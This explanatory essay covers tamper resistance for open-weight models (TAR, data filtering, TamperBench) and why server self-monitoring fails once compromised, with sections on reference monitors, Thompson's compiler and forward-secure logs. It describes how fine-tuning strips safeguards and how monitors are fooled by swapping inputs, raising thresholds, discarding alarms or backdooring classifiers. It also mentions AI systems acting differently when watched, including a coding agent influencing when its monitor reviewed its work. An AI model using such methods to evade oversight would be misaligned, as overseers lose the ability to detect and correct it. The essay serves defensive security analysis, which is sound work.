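One approach is to attack the model during training and adjust it until the attacks stop working. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) that does this. TAR starts with an ordinary safeguard, which trains the model to turn dangerous text into random-looking activations. It then simulates an attack of 64 fine-tuning steps, measures how the attacked model handles dangerous material, and uses the result to adjust the pre-attack weights so that the next attack will achieve less. For the tests on weapons knowledge, it repeated this cycle 750 times.

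If θ stands for the weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, the program looks for the θ that minimises:

a × average of D(attack(θ)) + b × R(θ)

D is low when the attacked model's predictions on dangerous text remain uncertain. R is low when the model, before any attack, still handles ordinary text well. The constants a and b set the balance between the two aims. An alternative design tried to maximize the attacker's training error. The error rose sharply for the first few steps, but the attacker then recovered. Rewarding uncertainty impeded the attacker throughout the simulated attack.

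Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model using WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over 24 to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. Random guessing would get 25% right.

| Subject | Original model | TAR before tampering | TAR after tampering | Best of four other methods after tampering |
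|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

The model resisted tampering well beyond the 64 steps it was trained against, but its accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points. A version meant to preserve refusals was much less effective. After tampering, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers from it succeeded, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

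The paper considers only fine-tuning, and TAR was weaker against some attacks that train a small set of added weights. Simulating attacks on a larger model would also take far more computation. When Tamirisa and colleagues included in the simulation a kind of attack that had defeated earlier versions, accuracy after that attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. This is encouraging for developers who can predict an attack, but it also suggests that the protection depends heavily on which attacks they anticipate. A tamperer can wait until the model is published and then try a different one.

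### Why the results depended on the test

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, examined TAR and a similar defence called RepNoise. They repeated three of the original attacks on TAR with the same code and 1,000 steps, but ran each attack five times, putting the training examples in a different random order each time. The original paper reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the new runs, the best of the five attempts at each attack raised accuracy above 60%, not far below that of the undefended model.

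Repeated attempts matter because the tamperer can keep the best result. If an attack works one time in five, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 67% with five independent attempts and 89% with ten. The original test of RepNoise used no random variation, so it could not have revealed this weakness.

Tamirisa and colleagues later confirmed the variation and traced part of the problem to a software fault. The tests had presented examples only in orders already used to train the defence. After they corrected the fault, the resistance held consistently for 500 steps but varied at 1,000. The revised paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps, down from thousands in an earlier version.

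Qi and colleagues also found that an early version of TAR still had much of the knowledge it appeared to have lost. It scored near chance in the standard question format, but above 45% when they put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. Tamirisa and colleagues found biology material in the data that was supposed to preserve ordinary abilities, removed it and trained a new version. The new version no longer revealed the knowledge when the format changed, but it often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model. The average loss in general knowledge was 10.6 points, so a buyer who knew only that figure would have badly underestimated the damage.

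A fair test therefore has to vary the random order, the training software, the attack's settings and the way testers ask questions and read the answers. It should also include ways of tampering other than fine-tuning, since *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run their own copy of a model may not need to change its weights. Testers must report the worst result as well as the average. If 24 of 26 attacks leave accuracy at 32% and two restore it to 70%, the average is about 35%, but a tamperer needs only one attack that works.

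Testers also have to check that the tampered model is still useful, because a model that complies with every harmful request but has lost most of its knowledge is of little use to an attacker. Qi and colleagues compare a well-stated claim to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating specifies the tools and the time, and a claim about a model's tamper resistance should specify both too.

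### Leaving dangerous material out

Another approach is to prevent the model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. A program first checked each document against a list of suspicious terms. About 91% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and passed immediately. A small classifier could then read the rest and decide which to remove. Operators use the same kind of cascade for misuse scores, but here a false alarm removes only one document out of hundreds of millions, so the researchers could filter more than necessary. Their strongest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the list had caught, more than 8% of the documents. Even with the classifier, filtering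 took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training had withstood. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text did not change the filtered models' scores on threat-related biology, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles how a model processes dangerous text.

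This is probably because safeguards added late tend to hide knowledge but leave most of it in the model, so a tamperer only has to uncover it, while someone tampering with a filtered model has to teach it the subject. That also explains why O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. A model can pick up a tendency from many kinds of text and needs no rare facts to act on it.

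The filtered models still did well on questions about dangerous information when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues note that the model may add little if someone can already find the right document. That is a fair point about a single fact, but weaker for a task that requires combining many documents.

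The researchers also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data. This didn't clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often made the filtered models score higher on the test. The models were small, had no chatbot training and were tested only on multiple-choice and similar questions, so the results may not carry over to a leading model. The researchers acknowledge that other attacks might work better than theirs. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes the more general objection stated in its title.

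### Later tests

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of safeguards added after the main training. It tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defences. It tried 40 variations of each attack on each model and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's general-knowledge score by no more than 10%. Harmfulness was scored from 0, for a refusal or useless answer, to 1, for a specific and convincing one. Every model reached at least 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it.

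TAR did better than most of the other defences, lowering the worst score by 0.12. But even before tampering, the TAR model answered only about 18% of the general-knowledge questions correctly, against 45% for the undefended model. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format. Hossain and colleagues also tried seven defences on three models and found none that both resisted the full set of attacks and preserved ordinary ability. In preliminary tests, models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as those with eight billion.

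Without the limit on lost ability, the most harmful version of one model scored 18% on general knowledge, down from 59%. A test without this limit could exaggerate the danger by counting a model that had become almost useless. *TamperTest*, another testing framework, measures safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning, so it can show whether a safeguard fails suddenly or weakens gradually.

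Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that designers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while in outside tests the best methods withstood only several hundred. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the same figure of several hundred for methods that try to make a model unlearn something.

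The 10,000-step figure for filtering also comes from the method's own designers, and TamperBench did not test filtered models. Casper and colleagues report successes from filtering out a whole field of science but not from filtering out a narrow topic, and one study found filtering ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers publish too little about what they removed for anyone to explain the difference with confidence. Filtering is also difficult for cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

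Filtering thus looks like the most promising method for a few well-defined kinds of knowledge, and no method reliably preserves refusals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly concludes that current safeguards typically fail across the full range of tampering.

### Is a higher price enough?

Some researchers think that making tampering harder or more expensive would stop most misuse. They have in mind someone with little money or skill who works alone and gives up after one failed attempt. Such obstacles also help with people who never meant to remove a safeguard. Against a much weaker attack that Hossain and colleagues designed, one carefully adjusted defence reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. Qi and colleagues agree that protection against accidental damage would be progress, provided its designers don't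 present it as protection against a determined adversary.

Others point out that once one person breaks a safeguard and publishes the modified model, everyone else can download it. Suppose 1,000 people have the skill to do this, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is over 99%. If breaking the safeguard cost $700,000 and 10,000 people used the published copy, the cost would average $70 per user. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

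This argument assumes that somebody is able and willing to publish. That is true of refusals, because many people want a model that never refuses, often for harmless reasons, and removing refusals is cheap. It is less certain for knowledge that a developer has filtered out. To restore that knowledge, a tamperer must collect specialised text, and O'Brien and colleagues think this may be the expensive part. They cite a cost of over $200,000 for producing the WMDP questions and data, and a truly dangerous collection could be harder to put together. The few people with the expertise to do it may have little need for the model, or good reasons not to share the result. Still, the data need to leak only once, and could then be used on the next model too.

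Neither argument is very reassuring about a well-funded group that works in secret, because it doesn't need anyone else's copy and a moderate price won't stop it. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that people who can pay to produce and weaponise an organism in a laboratory are unlikely to be put off by another $10,000 for computation. The post also warns that AI agents may soon do the engineering work, which would remove much of the skill barrier.

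Its author estimates that the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200 in computation. This is plausible, since O'Brien and colleagues report about 17 hours on two GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours, which comes to just under $6 an hour. The price will also fall as hardware and training methods improve. If costs fall by a factor r each year, a safeguard that must still cost B to break after t years has to cost this much today:

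C = B × rᵗ

The table applies this to a misuser with $10,000 and a safeguard meant to last three years.

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost to break today | Multiple of the $200 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (better hardware only) | $27,000 | 137 |
| 4.2 times (better hardware and methods) | $741,000 | 3,700 |

The faster rate is an uncertain extrapolation, and neither row includes the cost of data. The $200 figure is also for a small model. If the cost grew in proportion to the number of parameters, breaking the same safeguard on a model with 700 billion parameters would cost $20,000, slightly below the lower target. The author knew of no published measurements of how resistance changes with model size. Larger models learn from fewer examples, so the cost might grow more slowly than the number of parameters.

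The cost of training a similar model from scratch also limits the protection any safeguard can give, because nobody will pay more than that to break it. The post puts the cost of training Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter model of DNA sequences, at about $10 million. At the faster rate, that would fall to about $32,000 in four years. The post concludes that such safeguards can at best allow more time to develop other defences against biological threats.

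Governments and companies still disagree about whether to restrict open weights. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a US government report concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but recommended preparing to act if models became more capable. Anthropic and OpenAI favour keeping the most advanced models closed, while Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face favour openness. Withholding weights prevents independent researchers from studying a model directly and leaves more power with a few companies.

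*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls for developers to fine-tune a model for harmful purposes themselves and measure the worst result before release, so that they know what a tamperer could do with it. If a few hundred dollars of computation and readily available data restore a dangerous ability, the developer should assume that publishing the model makes that ability available too.

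## Why self-monitoring fails when the internals are corrupted

The developer of the sealed server keeps its model's weights private, so it can monitor how people use the model, which the publisher of an open-weight model can't do. But much of the monitoring happens on the server itself, where a classifier scores each conversation and another program sends the alarms to a reviewer. This is self-monitoring, in which the monitored system produces, processes or transmits the evidence about itself. An intruder who has taken over the server's main software may also control what the developer learns about the server.

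### The argument, premise by premise

The case against relying on self-monitoring has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Physical parts and programs produce a monitor's verdict.
2. An adversary who controls those parts and programs can choose the verdict.
3. An adversary who wants to stay hidden will choose the verdict that a sound system would give.
4. The verdict can therefore be the same whether or not the system is compromised, and in that case it tells the developer nothing.

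A server's hardware and software produce its verdict on itself, but an adversary who corrupts them still needs some skill to choose that verdict. A convincing false report has to arrive at the usual time, in the usual format, with about the usual number of small errors. If the server signs its reports, the adversary also needs the signing key, although TEE.fail showed that the owner of a machine can copy one. Not every adversary wants to stay hidden, and a thief may not mind an alarm that goes off after the file has been copied.

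The argument also applies only to reports that nothing is wrong. An intruder rarely has a reason to make the server report a break-in, so the developer should take such a report seriously even from a server it no longer trusts. The main exception is an intruder who sends false alarms to exhaust the reviewers.

### What an "all clear" is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the conclusion exact. In terms of odds, it reads:

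odds after the report = odds before × P(all clear | compromised) / P(all clear | sound)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If a compromised server is just as likely as a sound one to report "all clear", the ratio is 1 and the report doesn't change the odds.

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 1% chance that the server is compromised, or odds of 1 to 99. If we ignore false alarms, an uncompromised server always reports "all clear". A monitor that hasn't been tampered with catches 95% of compromises, so a compromised server reports "all clear" 5% of the time. An "all clear" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.05, which lowers the odds to 1 to 1,980 and the probability to about 0.05%. If the adversary controls the report and always writes "all clear", the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 1%.

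Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Let d be the honest monitor's detection rate and a the share of compromises in which the adversary can write the report. The likelihood ratio is then:

a + (1 − a) × (1 − d)

| Share of compromises in which the adversary writes the report | Chance that a compromised server reports "all clear" | Probability of compromise after an "all clear" |
|---|---|---|
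| None | 5% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 0.15% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 0.53% |
| All | 100% | 1% |

If the adversary can write the report half the time, a better detector barely helps. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% lowers the final probability of compromise only from 0.53% to 0.50%. Keeping the rate at 95% but protecting the monitor, so that the adversary can write the report in only 10% of compromises, lowers it to 0.15%.

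Querying the server again doesn't help much either. Even if an honest monitor's misses are independent from one day to the next, a second "all clear" lowers the probability of compromise only from 0.53% to 0.50%. A thousand more would leave it at 0.50%, because almost all the remaining risk comes from cases in which the adversary writes every report.

When the calculation includes false alarms, an unbroken run of good reports can even be a bad sign. Suppose a sound server raises a false alarm on one day in ten, and a corrupted one never raises any. A sound server would go thirty days without an alarm only about 4% of the time, so thirty quiet days would raise the developer's estimate that the server is corrupted from 1% to about 19%. An intruder could avoid this by faking an occasional false alarm, though a careless one might not think to do so.

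### Four places to corrupt a monitor

An adversary can defeat a monitor by controlling any one of its input, its code or weights, its threshold setting or its alarm channel. A check on one of these can miss a change to another.

| Place | What an intruder might do on the sealed server | What would still look normal |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Give the classifier a harmless conversation in place of the real one | The classifier's hash |
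| Code or weights | Replace the classifier with one that scores everything as harmless | The timing and format of the scores |
| Threshold setting | Raise the threshold above the highest possible score | The scores themselves |
| Alarm channel | Discard alarms before they reach the reviewer's queue | The classifier, its scores and the threshold |

The thief in ARC's vault corrupted the input, since the cameras and the recorder worked perfectly and the picture was false.

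The developer can test the whole chain by sending the server a conversation that should raise an alarm and checking whether the reviewer receives the alarm. This would expose a clumsy change in any of the four places, but it fails if the intruder can recognise the test and let that one alarm through. *On monitorability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2024) quotes two other researchers on a precedent in which Volkswagen programmed its engines to reduce emissions only when somebody was monitoring them. The regulators' instruments were accurate, but they measured only the reduced emissions.

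Somebody may also corrupt the monitor's weights before the developer installs it. Yampolskiy reports that Goldwasser and colleagues showed that whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor in it. With a secret key, the trainer can then change the classifier's output for any input by altering that input slightly. In the stronger version, no efficient procedure can tell the corrupted classifier from a clean one, even with full access to its code. For some kinds of backdoor, the trainer can use the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers used in training. If a developer bought a misuse classifier from such a supplier, the supplier could still control its output even if the developer guarded it perfectly.

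### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a standard for trustworthy monitors since 1972, when James Anderson (not the Anderson who studied smart cards) set out the idea of a reference monitor in a planning study for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Door locks could not stop a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could run their own programs.

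A reference monitor stands between programs and everything they might use, such as files, devices and other programs. It checks each attempted access against a list of what the user is allowed to do. Anderson required that the monitor be tamper-proof, that the system invoke it on every access, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely.

If a user can alter the monitor, its decisions can't be trusted. Any program the system exempts from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same conditions. The monitor also has to be small enough to verify, because otherwise no one can know that the other conditions hold. Hired attackers can show that a large system has a flaw, but they can't show that it has none.

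The misuse classifier on the sealed server fails on all counts. An intruder with control of the main software can alter it. The program that serves the model controls when the classifier runs, so the intruder can query the model without it. Nobody can completely analyse a classifier with billions of parameters. An activation probe is much smaller, but its size doesn't protect its input, which the watched model produces.

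The guarantee processor in the FlexHEG design comes much closer to being a reference monitor, because all the accelerator's data pass through it and its designers kept it simple enough to check. But a reference monitor can be small because it enforces simple rules, such as one that no program may send the weights file over the network. A short list of permissions can't determine whether a question about bacteria comes from a student or a would-be poisoner, and nobody knows how to build a small, fully verified program that can.

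### Thompson's compiler

Thompson's 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed that being able to read a monitor's source code isn't enough reason to trust it. The lecture describes a corrupted version of a compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into an executable, the form a computer runs.

Compilers are often written in the language they translate, so an old version of the compiler produces the new one. Thompson pointed out that a compiler can therefore contain information that is no longer in its source code. His harmless example was the code for a special character. A programmer first writes in the compiler's source that the character's code is 11, compiles it, and then replaces the number in the source with the character's symbol. The old executable translates the symbol to 11 and passes the number on to the next version, so the 11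 now exists only in the executable.

A hidden instruction can survive in the same way. Thompson's compiler detected when it was compiling the Unix login program and added a secret password that would open any account. It also detected when it was compiling a new version of itself, and inserted the code for both changes into that version. He could then delete every trace from the source code, so that reading the source of either program would reveal nothing wrong. Recompiling the clean source with this compiler would put the backdoor back.

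Thompson concluded that no amount of "source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people who use untrusted code. He used a compiler as his example, but the same trick would work in other programs that handle programs, or in a processor's microcode, and it gets harder to detect at each lower level. The source code is in effect a report of what the program does, and the adversary controls the software or hardware that determines whether the program matches it.

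Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* reports that Thompson did plant such a compiler, though he never released it to the public. A bug made it one byte longer each time someone recompiled it. Its users noticed and tinkered with it until its self-copying part broke, but Thompson wasn't sure they ever understood what they had found. Criminals have since used simpler versions of the trick. In 2015, attackers persuaded app developers to use a counterfeit copy of Apple's programming tools, which added malicious code to more than 4,000 iPhone and iPad apps by one security firm's estimate. Reviewing those apps' source code would not have revealed the malicious code.

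The sealed server's monitor can therefore be corrupted even when its hash is correct and its source file is clean. If the developer's compiler is corrupt, the developer computes the expected hash from a corrupted executable, and the hash in the server's signed report matches it.

### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler's reply, which develops an idea of Henry Spencer's, is called diverse double-compiling. In the simplest case, the supplier says that it produced the suspect compiler by using it to compile its own source code. The check has three steps:

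1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler's executable.

The program from step 1 will look different from the suspect compiler because a different compiler made it. But if both are faithful translations of the same source, they must produce identical output from identical input. If the suspect compiler contains a hidden instruction that isn't in its source, its executable won't match the output of step 2. Wheeler proved this formally and tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one that had been deliberately corrupted, and it detected the corruption.

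The check assumes that the second compiler contains nothing that would affect the comparison, though it may be slow or even malicious in some unrelated way. An attacker therefore has to corrupt both compilers in a coordinated way, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack. The suspect compiler must also be deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input, but the second compiler need not be.

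A successful comparison with a second compiler is much stronger evidence if the two compilers are unrelated, as Bayes' rule shows. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the suspect compiler is corrupt. Checking it against itself leaves that probability at 1%. If, when the suspect is corrupt, the second compiler has a 1% chance of having the matching corruption, a successful comparison lowers the probability to about 0.01%. If the two share so much history that the chance of matching corruption is 20%, the probability falls only to about 0.2%.

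Wheeler is similarly cautious about the first public use of his method by others. They compiled GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a clean starting point for building a whole operating system, on three versions of Linux and got identical results. All three used some version of GCC and shared many other components, so he thinks the match adds only limited confidence.

A match also shows only that the executable corresponds to the source code, so somebody still has to read the source. Wheeler notes that the method wouldn't typically detect a case like the one discovered in 2016, when a Microsoft compiler was quietly adding calls that reported on users' programs. He considers hardware harder to check than software because it is difficult to test whether two chips are equal. Model weights would also be difficult to check, because large training runs seldom produce exactly the same weights twice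 and a second run would cost as much as the first.

### When a self-check still helps

Corruption is often partial, and an intruder who controls one part of a server may not control the part that reports on it. A thief with a customer's API key can send any request but can't change the classifier. An insider who can edit the threshold may have no access to the record of who edited it. In such cases the server's report keeps much of its value, as the middle rows of the "all clear" table show. But the developer usually doesn't know which row applies, because it would have to rely on the same server to find out how far the intruder got.

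A monitor may also raise the alarm before the intruder reaches it. Suppose the server checks its software once a minute, and an intruder's changes are visible for 30 seconds before the intruder takes over the monitor. A check falls within those 30 seconds half the time and notices the changes in 95% of those cases, so the monitor catches 47.5% of intruders and reports "all clear" for the rest. Checking every 30 seconds would raise the detection rate to 95%. The alarm has to leave the machine at once, because an intruder can delete one that is still waiting there. If a supplier altered the server before delivery, the monitor has no such time to detect the change before it is compromised.

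Many faults are accidental, such as disk failures, bad updates and staff loading the wrong file. A self-check remains just as effective against these, and it can also catch intruders who don't know it exists. A model that judges its own work is a weaker check even on accidental errors, because the faults that caused an error may also keep the model from detecting it.

Suppose the 1% chance of a problem consists of a 0.9% chance of accidents and weak intruders, which the monitor catches 95% of the time, and a 0.1% chance of an adversary who can write the report. An "all clear" lowers the total to about 0.15%, so the self-check is well worth running. But it also raises the capable adversary's share of the remaining risk from a tenth to about 69%. An operator who takes the lower total as general reassurance will worry less about that adversary, even though the report gave no evidence about that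 threat.

### Is monitoring impossible?

Some researchers make the much broader claim that nobody can reliably monitor advanced AI. Yampolskiy published his version as *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), then made much the same argument in a journal article with a milder title. He defines monitorability as the ability to predict a system's advanced capabilities and unsafe effects before they occur, which is far more ambitious than noticing that someone has changed a threshold.

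His reasons vary in strength. People react too slowly to supervise fast systems, and large models turn out to have abilities nobody tested for. He also draws on Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to stop cooperating, and on the observer effect, in which a system behaves differently because it can tell someone is watching. Both are good reasons to give little weight to a clean record, and both closely resemble the third premise above.

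Other arguments in the article don't fully support its conclusions. It argues that nobody can detect emergent abilities in advance "by definition", but a definition can't settle whether a particular ability will surprise testers. It also cites Stephen Wolfram's idea that some systems are so complex that the only way to learn what they will do is to run them. This would rule out shortcuts to prediction but not tripwires, which respond to events after they happen. The article variously says that accurate monitoring is impossible, that it is "likely to be impossible", and that people can't foresee some capabilities. The last claim is the most plausible, and monitoring would still have many uses if it were true.

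*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves a related claim, that no checker can always tell whether a program would harm people. The proof starts from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input. Suppose a perfect harm checker existed. For any program that is harmless in isolation, someone could build a new one that runs it to the end and then does something harmful. The new program would cause harm only if the original stops, so by checking the new program for harm, the checker would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

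Rice's theorem, which Alfonseca and colleagues also cite, extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide for every program whether it is safe, honest or intelligent.

The proof is sound, but it only rules out a checker that works for every program. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) accepts the result "only for arbitrary programs". A program that prints one word and stops, for example, is easy to check. Alfonseca and colleagues also require a containment strategy to block harmful programs and allow all others. A cautious operator can drop the second requirement, run only the programs that it can prove safe, and block the rest. This lets no harmful program through, though the theorem implies that it will also block some harmless ones.

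Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They acknowledge that engineers formally verify restricted programs, for instance in train scheduling, but argue that a superintelligence couldn't work under such restrictions, because it would take the state of the whole world as its input. They may be right, but this is a judgement about which systems would be useful, and the theorem doesn't prove it.

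*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) concludes that developers should build systems from parts already proved safe, instead of trying to verify an arbitrary finished model. It also recommends systems that always stop. An ordinary neural network always stops because it performs a fixed number of operations on an input of fixed size, so in principle someone could try every input and check every output. An input of L bits has 2ᴸ possible values. For 300 bits, which is fewer than 40 characters of text, that is about 10⁹⁰, far too many to check in practice.

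They therefore suggest a filter, in which a separate program judges each output as it appears and the system replaces any rejected output with a harmless reply. Every output then satisfies the judge, however unpredictable the model is. This guarantee covers only single outputs, and it fails when the model runs in a loop as an agent, unless something forces the loop to stop. Melo and colleagues concede that the main difficulty is defining a good judge. The guarantee also assumes that nobody has altered the judge, which is the first of Anderson's conditions. An intruder on the sealed server could break the guarantee by altering the judge, even though the mathematics would still be correct.

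In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) responds to Melo and colleagues. He grants that one can in principle check a single fixed, finite system. But he argues that an AGI would keep rewriting itself, so a guarantee would have to cover every finite system it might become. Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem rules out a general procedure for this. Nor can any procedure decide, for every system certified as safe today, whether it will still be safe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate.

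An operator can accept this and still require a new check after each change, keeping the old version whenever the check fails or produces no result. That slows the system down and blocks some harmless improvements. Gumbau Mezquita describes containment methods as giving up generality, speed or exactness, and companies that test each update before release already make this kind of sacrifice. The check would be much harder to impose on a system that could install its own updates without approval, because the system would control the check meant to restrain it.

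He also rejects having one AGI supervise another, because a supervisor able to audit a general intelligence would have to be one itself, and would need its own supervisor. This follows if the supervisor has to certify everything the system might ever do, but many useful checks require much less. For example, the outside login service that checks for the decoy credential only has to compare a name with a list, and it will record the attempt however intelligent the intruder is.

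## Monitors placed outside the system they watch

The outside login service's report is useful evidence because an intruder on the sealed server can't write it. The developer can move other monitors out of the intruder's reach too. But a monitor in a separate program, or even on a separate machine, may share enough with the server for one action to corrupt both.

### What independence means

Two components are independent to the extent that no single fault or act of corruption affects both. To judge this, an operator can ask whether they share hardware, software, model weights, administrators, suppliers or an alarm channel. On the sealed server, the answers depend on where the monitor runs:

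| Where the monitor runs | What it shares with the server's main software | What it can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Another process on the server | Hardware, operating system, administrators, usually the alarm channel | Conversations, activations and files |
| Separate virtual machine on the server | Hardware, hypervisor and owner | Whatever the main virtual machine passes to it |
| Device on the data centre's network | Owner, building and perhaps suppliers | The amount, timing and destination of traffic |
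| Gateway on the developer's premises | The developer's staff and perhaps suppliers | Requests and replies that pass through it |
| Outside login service | Almost nothing | Uses of the decoy credential |

A monitor that runs as another process on the same server is only weakly separated from the system it watches. The operating system normally stops one program from changing another's files, but an intruder who controls the operating system can lift that restriction. To prevent this, no account on the server, including the administrator's, can have permission to change the monitor. The developer can put the monitor on a second computer that has its own administrators and accepts only new records from the server. An intruder on the server can then send false records but can't change or delete those that have already arrived.

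The server can still influence this monitor through what it sends. A malformed record might exploit a flaw in the program that reads it, and a conversation might contain text meant to mislead a language model that reviews it. The developer should therefore keep the receiving program simple and treat everything from the server as untrusted.

The most independent monitors in the table also tend to collect the least information. The login service receives no information about what customers ask the model. A gateway reads each request before the server does, so an intruder on the server can't substitute a harmless one, but the gateway misses anything the server sends by another route. An activation probe may detect patterns that the gateway can't, but it depends on the server to supply the activations. A developer that wants both independence and detailed information will probably need more than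 one monitor.

A monitor's independence also depends on who the adversary is. The data centre's owner can't reach a gateway on the developer's premises, but a dishonest employee of the developer may be able to change both the gateway and the server.

A separate monitor can't detect anything when it isn't running. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layered monitoring the company now uses on its own models. The technology news site Diario TI (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its July incident began in evaluations where its misalignment monitors weren't running, and that in September its monitors flagged a breach within 15 minutes.

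Coverage can also look more complete than it is. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that less than 0.1% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic remained outside its monitoring. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later tested the version of the monitor in use until 21 July 2026. According to Diario TI's description of their summary, about 10% of the Codex coding agent traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. They also found that an agent's own behaviour affected when the monitor examined its work, so the monitor was less independent than its separate software suggested. The two percentages may refer to different periods or count different things. OpenAI says it has corrected most of the faults.

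### Logs that a later intruder can't rewrite

After a break-in, investigators rely on the server's log, which the intruder may have edited. Immediately sending each record to another computer prevents most such tampering, but the connection may fail or the server may have to work offline. A forward-secure log protects records that are still on the server. Bellare and Yee defined this property in 1997. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that needs little computation.

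The basic design uses a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag computed from a record and a secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the tag again to check whether the record has changed, and nobody can produce a valid tag without it. The server and a trusted computer elsewhere start with the same key, K₁. For each record Mᵢ, the server takes three steps:

1. It computes the tag tᵢ = MAC(Kᵢ, Mᵢ) and stores it with the record.
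2. It computes the next key by hashing the current one: Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ).
3. It erases the old key, Kᵢ.

Suppose an intruder takes over after record 1,000. They find K₁₀₀₁ in memory and can compute every later key, but they can't reverse the hash to get K₁₀₀₀ or any earlier one. If they change record 700, they can't make a valid tag for the new version. The trusted computer still has K₁, so it can compute K₇₀₀ and detect the change. It would also detect the removal of record 700, because record 701 would move into its place and its tag wouldn't match K₇₀₀. Schneier and Kelsey's method also prevents the intruder from reading the earlier records.

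The intruder can write anything in records 1,001 onwards and give them valid tags. In their patent on the method, Schneier and Kelsey accept that nobody can trust these later records. The server should therefore record an event before acting on it, for instance by logging a login attempt before granting access. If the key changes every hour instead of after every record, an intruder who arrives 50 minutes into the hour can also rewrite the previous 50 minutes of records.

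The protection also depends on the server erasing its old keys. If a backup contains K₁, an intruder can compute the whole chain and forge every record. The owner of the sealed server could copy K₁ from its memory on the first day, so an ordinary forward-secure log is little use against the owner. The developer would have to keep the current key in a tamper-responsive module, and would still have to trust the software that chooses what to record.

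The trusted computer also has K₁, so whoever controls it can forge records. This matters if the developer and the data centre's owner dispute what the log contains. *BAF and FI-BAF* (Yavuz, Ning and Reiter, 2012) presents publicly verifiable schemes, in which people can check a log without being able to forge it.

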